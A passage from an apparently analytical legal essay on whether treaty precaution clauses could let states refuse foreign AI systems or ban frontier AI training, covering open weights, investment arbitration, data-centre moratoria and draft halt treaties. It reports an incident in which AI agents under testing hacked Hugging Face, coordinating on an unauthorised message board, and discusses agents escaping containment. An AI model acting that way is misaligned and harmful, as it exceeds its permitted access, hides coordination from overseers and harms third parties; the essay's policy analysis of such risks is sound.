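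The clause would also bind only the states that accepted it. Most of the Miami Group stayed out of the Protocol, and the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, might stay out of an AI treaty. If they did, the *EC–Biotech* panel's reasoning suggests that a WTO panel would not have to take the clause into account in a complaint from either country.

### Remote access, updates and copied weights

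Foreign AI systems are harder to stop at the border than seed, because people can use a model on a foreign server without anything passing through customs. Users can disguise their location, and a local company can build a product on a foreign model without telling its customers. The practical response is to regulate the provider by requiring it to turn away local users, and fining it or blocking its payments if it does not. Anthropic's response to the June 2026 order shows that a developer can quickly switch off access to a hosted model, though that order came from its home government. A small country has far less power over a company with no staff or property there, and the company may leave the market.

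Updates are a problem because the system an authority assessed may not be the one people are using a few months later. If every small correction needed a new 60-day notice, providers would delay security fixes. If no update needed one, a company could give notice of a weak model and then replace it with a strong one under the same name. A sensible rule would require a new notification when the provider has retrained the system substantially or when its scores on tests of dangerous abilities rise above an agreed level. The provider would have to run those tests and report the results honestly, and the authority would need a way to check them.

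Open-weight models are the hardest for a state to refuse. Moonshot, a Chinese company, made the trained parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro public in November 2026. Anyone can now download, copy and run them without Moonshot's involvement. Refusing a model after publication is like trying to recall a gene that has already spread among wild plants, except that a file crosses a border in hours. Druzin and colleagues make the general point that AI is code, and that anyone with enough computing power can run it.

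A state can exert some control through hosting. Serving a model of this size to many people takes expensive hardware, so the state can forbid its data centres and cloud companies to offer the model. It can also order model-sharing websites to block downloads from within the country. These rules would stop most businesses but few determined criminals, and they would not affect small models that run on a laptop.

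Public purchasing rules are the simplest way for a state to refuse a foreign AI system, but copies of the system make even these rules hard to enforce. The American order on DeepSeek covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes as a major challenge to track. An agency may not know which model is inside the software it has bought, so governments could require suppliers to disclose this.

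Only a control imposed before publication would prevent an open-weight model from spreading, and only the developer's home state can impose one. China proposed limits on exports of certain advanced AI models in October 2026, according to Chan. An importing state cannot demand such limits under a clause like Article 10(6), because the clause concerns the importing state's own territory.

### The lesson of modified crops

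Critics of precaution doubt that anyone should copy the rules on modified organisms. Andrew Grotto's 2019 essay *Genetically Modified Organisms*, which its subtitle calls a precautionary tale for AI governance, describes modified crops in terms plainly meant to remind readers of AI. In his account, the technology promised great benefits, came largely from American companies and seemed safe to most scientists, while some commentators warned of a planet-wide catastrophe.

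In the same year, the American writers Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin made the economic objection that precaution would limit innovation and discourage people from adopting AI, slowing growth and social progress. John McGinnis, another critic whom Druzin and colleagues discuss, wants to postpone rules on existential risk until regulators know more, because he considers the benefits of AI certain and the catastrophe uncertain. People have also long suspected that precaution hides protectionism. A government with a national AI company could easily cite uncertainty as a reason to refuse a foreign competitor's system.

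Druzin and colleagues answer that it could be too late to act by the time there is proof. They add that Principle 15 calls for cost-effective measures, which means choosing the cheapest way to reach a goal, not proving that the benefits exceed the costs. They note that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of precaution, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. This is a fair reply to McGinnis about the gravest risks, but it gives weaker support for banning a chatbot whose worst plausible effect is bad advice.

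*Go Mobilize*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the same history as a success and treats the protests against modified crops as a useful guide for people who want to pause AI. Protesters faced powerful companies and had no clear disaster to point to, yet they helped bring about Europe's de facto moratorium in the late 1990s. But the European side failed to defend that moratorium in *EC–Biotech*, which makes it a less encouraging example for government lawyers.

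The crop cases count most heavily against refusals with no end date and no research behind them. A rule that makes refusals lapse after a year unless the government reviews them would partly answer that objection, though companies would still face the cost of sudden bans. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) raised that complaint about the American order of June 2026, warning developers that the government could suspend their main products with little notice. Sixty days' notice and published reasons would have improved on that order, but a government that believed a model was dangerous would not want to wait sixty days if people were already using it. The model clause would need an emergency power for such cases, and governments would be tempted to use it often.

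## Whether a similar clause could let states refuse frontier AI training

A government that fears frontier AI may want to keep out finished systems and also to stop developers from training new ones on its territory. Training sets a model's parameters by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and training a frontier model can occupy a large data centre for weeks or months.

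A state already has authority over its own territory, so it does not need a treaty clause to forbid frontier AI training there. Other treaties can make a ban expensive, and a clause might help a little in those cases. But it would not stop a company from training the same model in another country.

### The power to forbid training

Under international law, a state may regulate what people do on its territory unless it has accepted a rule to the contrary. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. A lawyer advising on a training ban therefore checks whether any treaty forbids it, since no treaty needs to permit it. The government still needs authority under national law, and federal or EU rules may further limit what a US state or an EU member can do.

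Article 10(6) of the Protocol would be an awkward template for a clause letting states refuse frontier AI training, because it concerns "the import of the living modified organism in question". A foreign company that trains a model in a local data centre may import the chips, but the model is created inside the country, so the state has no import of the model to refuse.

The Protocol presupposes that states can regulate work within their own borders. Article 2(2), in the text from the Centre for International Law, requires Parties to ensure that the "development", transport and release of LMOs are carried out in a way that prevents or reduces risks to biodiversity. A government that objects to contained use in a laboratory relies on its own law, as it would if it objected to AI training in a data centre.

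### Training compared with contained use

Contained use requires a physical structure and measures that effectively limit an organism's contact with the outside. Training a model easily meets the first condition if it happens in one data centre, and less clearly if the developer spreads the work over several sites. Developers can also take measures such as cutting the training computers off from the internet, restricting who may copy the parameters and recording what the system does.

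It is much less certain that these measures work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and they examined the incident on OpenAI's premises.

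A modified bacterium can leak out of a tank but does not look for a way out, whereas an AI agent that can write and run programs may find a weakness in its containment that its developers overlooked. A thief could also copy the model's parameters. Many developers let their own staff use new models before release, which puts the models in contact with real software and networks.

So training resembles contained use only if the model stays contained. A national law could follow the Protocol's logic and treat training as contained as long as the developer meets strict standards for internet access, theft prevention and monitoring. A developer that didn't meet them would need the same approval as for a public release. The standards could become stricter as tests show the model to be more capable, much as the European Union requires stricter containment for riskier micro-organisms.

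### Investors, services and trade deals

No tribunal has ruled on a ban on AI training, so how one would rule has to be inferred from other disputes. Investment treaties could be the most expensive obstacle to a ban. They protect foreign owners of property such as data centres, and most let an owner take the host state to arbitration. The owner could argue that a training ban amounts to expropriation without compensation, or that it breaks a promise of fair and equitable treatment.

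Tribunals have often accepted restrictions adopted for public safety. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company challenged California's ban on a petrol additive made with its methanol. The tribunal held that a non-discriminatory rule adopted for a public purpose and with due process is not an expropriation, unless the government had specifically promised the investor not to adopt such a rule.

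That exception could matter a great deal for data centres, because governments compete to attract them. Suppose that in 2027 a country promises a foreign company fifteen years of stable rules, and in 2029 its parliament forbids large training runs. The company would have a much stronger claim than one that had received no promise. Its losses would depend on how else it could use the data centre, which might keep most of its value if the law still allowed the company to run finished models for customers.

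A state may have to pay compensation for a ban even when it has a serious safety concern. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion over its accelerated exit from nuclear energy, partly because its constitutional court had required compensation. Vattenfall, a Swedish company and one of the four, had also taken Germany to arbitration. A state considering a training ban would do better to pass it before the data centres are built.

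In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), the tobacco company challenged Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets, and the tribunal let Uruguay rely on the World Health Organization's tobacco convention and the evidence behind it instead of conducting its own studies. An international clause and shared assessments could similarly help a small country with few AI experts. But it was already well established that smoking kills, so the case did not test a ban based on an unmeasured danger.

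Services commitments raise a different problem. A company that trains a model for its own use may not be supplying a service, but a data centre that rents out its computers is. If the host state has opened that sector to foreign suppliers, the exporting state could use *US–Gambling* to argue that a ban unlawfully limits the number of suppliers to zero. The host state could answer that it is regulating one use of the computers, not the number of suppliers, and it is unclear which argument would succeed.

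Bilateral trade deals may interfere with enforcement more than with the ban itself. Inspectors might need to see a developer's programs to check what a data centre is computing, and a promise not to demand source code as a condition of doing business, like the one Malaysia made, could hinder them. A chip supplier can also apply pressure that no tribunal will review.

| Constraint | What a certainty clause would add | What it would not change |
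|---|---|---|
| Investment treaties | Support for the ban's purpose, and a warning to later investors | Specific promises to an owner, or compensation for an expropriation |
| Services commitments | An argument that the ban is necessary although nobody can measure the danger | The rights of states that reject the clause, or the duty to treat local companies the same way |
| Bilateral trade deals | Priority over the deal, if both states have agreed to it | Threats of tariffs or of cutting off chips |

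### Moratoria on data centres

Governments have begun to restrict large data centres, but the measures now in force mostly concern electricity, water and land. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) describes the clearest example, an order that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 14 July 2026. The order suspends the state's discretionary environmental permits for new or expanded data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, unless the application was already complete. The suspension lasts until the state finishes a study of energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities.

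The study does not cover the danger of the models. The order was not intended to restrict frontier training and would be badly designed for that purpose. It applies to data centres for ordinary storage as well as AI, exempts facilities used mainly for research, and does not limit training at existing facilities. A developer could also stay below 50 megawatts or use a data centre in another state.

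Other governments have acted on similar grounds. Hürriyet Daily News' *Data center battles marking politics worldwide* reports that Amsterdam has restricted data centre construction because space and electricity are limited, and that Denmark plans to put new data centres last in the queue for grid connections. Australia has announced a law to make large data centres pay for or supply new power. Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026) reports that by August 2026 most American states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

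Two American bills do rely on the risks of AI. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on a long list of subjects. One of these laws would require federal approval of AI products before release, so that they do not threaten "the future of humanity". The others would deal with matters such as jobs, electricity bills, the climate and union labour. This bill, too, would let training continue in existing data centres.

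The second bill, from September 2026, would restrict AI development directly. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describe it in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as a permanent ban on systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The first definition is so broad that a court might have to decide whether some existing models already meet it.

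Senator Sanders's argument resembles precaution. He called it "fairly insane" that the industry does not know where AI may go next, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His bill with Casar would require companies to submit plans before they develop a system and obtain approval before they release it. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

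None of these measures depends on an international clause about scientific certainty. Their sponsors needed votes or executive powers, which a treaty would not have given them.

The reasons for a moratorium still matter if someone challenges it. If a government that fears AI cited only the electricity grid, because power shortages are easier to prove, the moratorium would lose its justification once the company built its own power station. An investor could also use ministers' speeches about AI to argue that the stated reason was a pretext. A government with both concerns should state both and support each with its own evidence.

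### When the training takes place abroad

The Protocol's clauses on lack of scientific certainty concern harm "in the Party of import", but a state that bans AI training on its territory can still be harmed by a model trained abroad. Refusing to admit a finished system has the same weakness.

A domestic training ban removes some local dangers. Thieves could not steal frontier models from the country's data centres if none were held there, and an escaped system would be less likely to launch its attack from the country's computers. The government would also be less likely to face complaints from its neighbours. These benefits are small compared with the catastrophes that lead people to propose such bans.

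The Hugging Face incident shows that a model can harm third parties before anyone offers it for sale. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the models broke out during testing. A rule on imports would not have applied, because OpenAI had not yet submitted the models for anyone's approval. Both companies are American, so the case was not a dispute between states, but agents with internet access could as easily have attacked a company abroad.

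The agents attacked during testing, not training. A law that covers only training runs would not apply to this, so lawmakers would also have to regulate testing and internal use.

Articles 16(3) and 17 of the Protocol fit such escapes better than the certainty clauses do. Article 16(3) requires Parties to take measures to prevent LMOs from crossing borders unintentionally. If a release may lead to such a crossing with significant harmful effects, Article 17 requires the state where the release happened to notify affected states as soon as it knows, and to consult them immediately. An AI treaty could place the same duties on the state where the training takes place, which is the only state that can inspect the data centre without another government's consent.

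If Druzin and colleagues are right that states already have a duty to regulate AI, a country that fears foreign training could accuse the host state of breaking international law. That claim would be hard to win while lawyers disagree about whether precaution covers training, and most states can refuse to appear before an international court. A country that wants to stop foreign training therefore has to influence the host state by other means.

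### Refusing together

Several states could ban frontier training at the same time, but the effect would depend on which states joined. A ban by twenty countries without large data centres would have little effect, because they do no frontier training. The United States and China matter most because the leading developers are based there. If one of the two introduced strict rules, other countries could make a difference by refusing to host the training instead.

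Countries that control the supply of chips have more influence. Frontier training depends on advanced chips, many of them made in Taiwan, and on Dutch machines for making them. A group of supplier countries could sell only to countries with adequate rules. Sanders's data-centre bill would do a version of this by forbidding American exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale training, to countries without laws comparable to those the bill demands. But the required laws also cover labour and electricity policy, so even a country with excellent safety rules might not qualify.

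Access to markets could serve the same purpose. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or models. A state would qualify if inspectors found that its oversight of AI met international standards. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those states. Both restrictions could be conditions of certification, so each newly certified state would add to the pressure on the uncertified ones.

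A rule about safe training would reach further than the certainty clauses, which do not cover objections to how the exporting country farms. Under such a rule, a state could refuse a harmless product because of how or where its developer trained the model behind it. The clause would have to drop the limit to local effects and refer to an agreed standard for training.

Trade law does not rule out such conditions. In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body found that the United States had treated exporting countries unfairly in applying its ban on shrimp caught without protection for sea turtles. In 2001 it accepted a revised version that let those countries use other methods that protected turtles about as well. A rule on AI training would be easier to defend if it likewise accepted different methods with comparable results. But the shrimp rule concerned goods and a known danger, so the comparison gives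 limited support to a ban on AI services over a danger that scientists still dispute.

The threat of losing a market works only on developers who want that market. The European Union could probably use it, but a country of three million people could not. The threat would not deter a government that trained a model for its own army. If the danger arises during training or testing, refusing the finished product comes too late, unless the developer had already changed its methods because it expected the refusal.

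### Draft treaties that require a halt

A treaty could also oblige its parties to stop. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The agreement would postpone superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), potentially for decades. The parties would limit the scale of training, track AI chips and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer.

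The draft follows from a belief that the danger is the same wherever a superhuman AI is built. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns of probable catastrophe if "anyone, anywhere" builds one with present methods. On this view, a country gains almost nothing if it alone refuses frontier training.

Article 10(6) lets a government that cannot measure a danger either refuse or admit the organism, whereas the proposed halt would bind everyone for as long as safety remained in doubt. The proposal's introduction considers how governments should respond even if the chance of human extinction were "only" 10 per cent. The findings in Sanders's data-centre bill quote a call from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a similar ban, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe.

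This places the burden of proof on those who want to continue. It avoids waiting for evidence from a catastrophe, but scientists may never reach a broad consensus, and a few determined sceptics could argue indefinitely that none existed. The parties would need to specify who decides and by what test. They could, for example, fix an initial period for the halt and have a new international body set the conditions for ending it.

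The evidence for the danger is also unusual, because figures such as 10 per cent are experts' judgements rather than observed frequencies. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. A WTO panel would be unlikely to accept a survey as a risk assessment. States can still agree to a halt on any evidence that persuades them, because a treaty's force comes from their consent.

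That consent is missing. In the published version of the MIRI proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) think the proposal would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but they concede that there is no political will for this. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text for general readers from If Anyone Builds It, says that its writers are not well versed in international law and expect governments to divide its contents among several treaties. In September 2026 President Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

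### What a permission cannot do

A clause that only permits refusal leaves a government free to follow its own interests, which may favour training even when the world as a whole would be better off without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a training run would bring its host country $100 billion but carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that costs the world $50 trillion. The expected loss to the world is $500 billion, but if the host bears a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is only $50 billion. A right to refuse would not change the host's decision, because the host gains on balance even though the world loses heavily.

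Even a government that thought the training run's risks to itself outweighed the benefits might allow it if it expected the company to move the work to a neighbouring country. It would lose the income by refusing and still face nearly the same danger. Developers have described their own position in similar terms. According to the findings in the data-centre bill, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down on a similar condition. Greg Casar, the superintelligence bill's sponsor in the House, told reporters that some in the technology industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

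A shared obligation changes this calculation, provided each side can check that the others comply. Governments accepted a shared obligation in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which required cuts in chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They agreed to it before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica, and they restricted trade in the chemicals with states that stayed out. So governments can reach a binding agreement while the evidence is still uncertain. But industry could develop substitutes for those chemicals, whereas governments expect frontier AI to bring wealth and military power that they could not get any other way.

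Until there is such an agreement, a clause permitting refusal could still make it less risky for a country to act first. A small country that banned large training runs could cite the clause in its defence if an investor complained. It could also publish its reasons, require developers to report accidents and share what it learned with other governments. If several countries used the same definitions and thresholds, they would have less to negotiate when a larger state became interested.

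A parliament could also pass a ban on frontier AI training that takes effect only once countries with, say, 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power have adopted equivalent limits. The country could then promise to stop without first losing data centres to its neighbours. Reaching 60 per cent would almost certainly require the United States, so training would continue until it joined.
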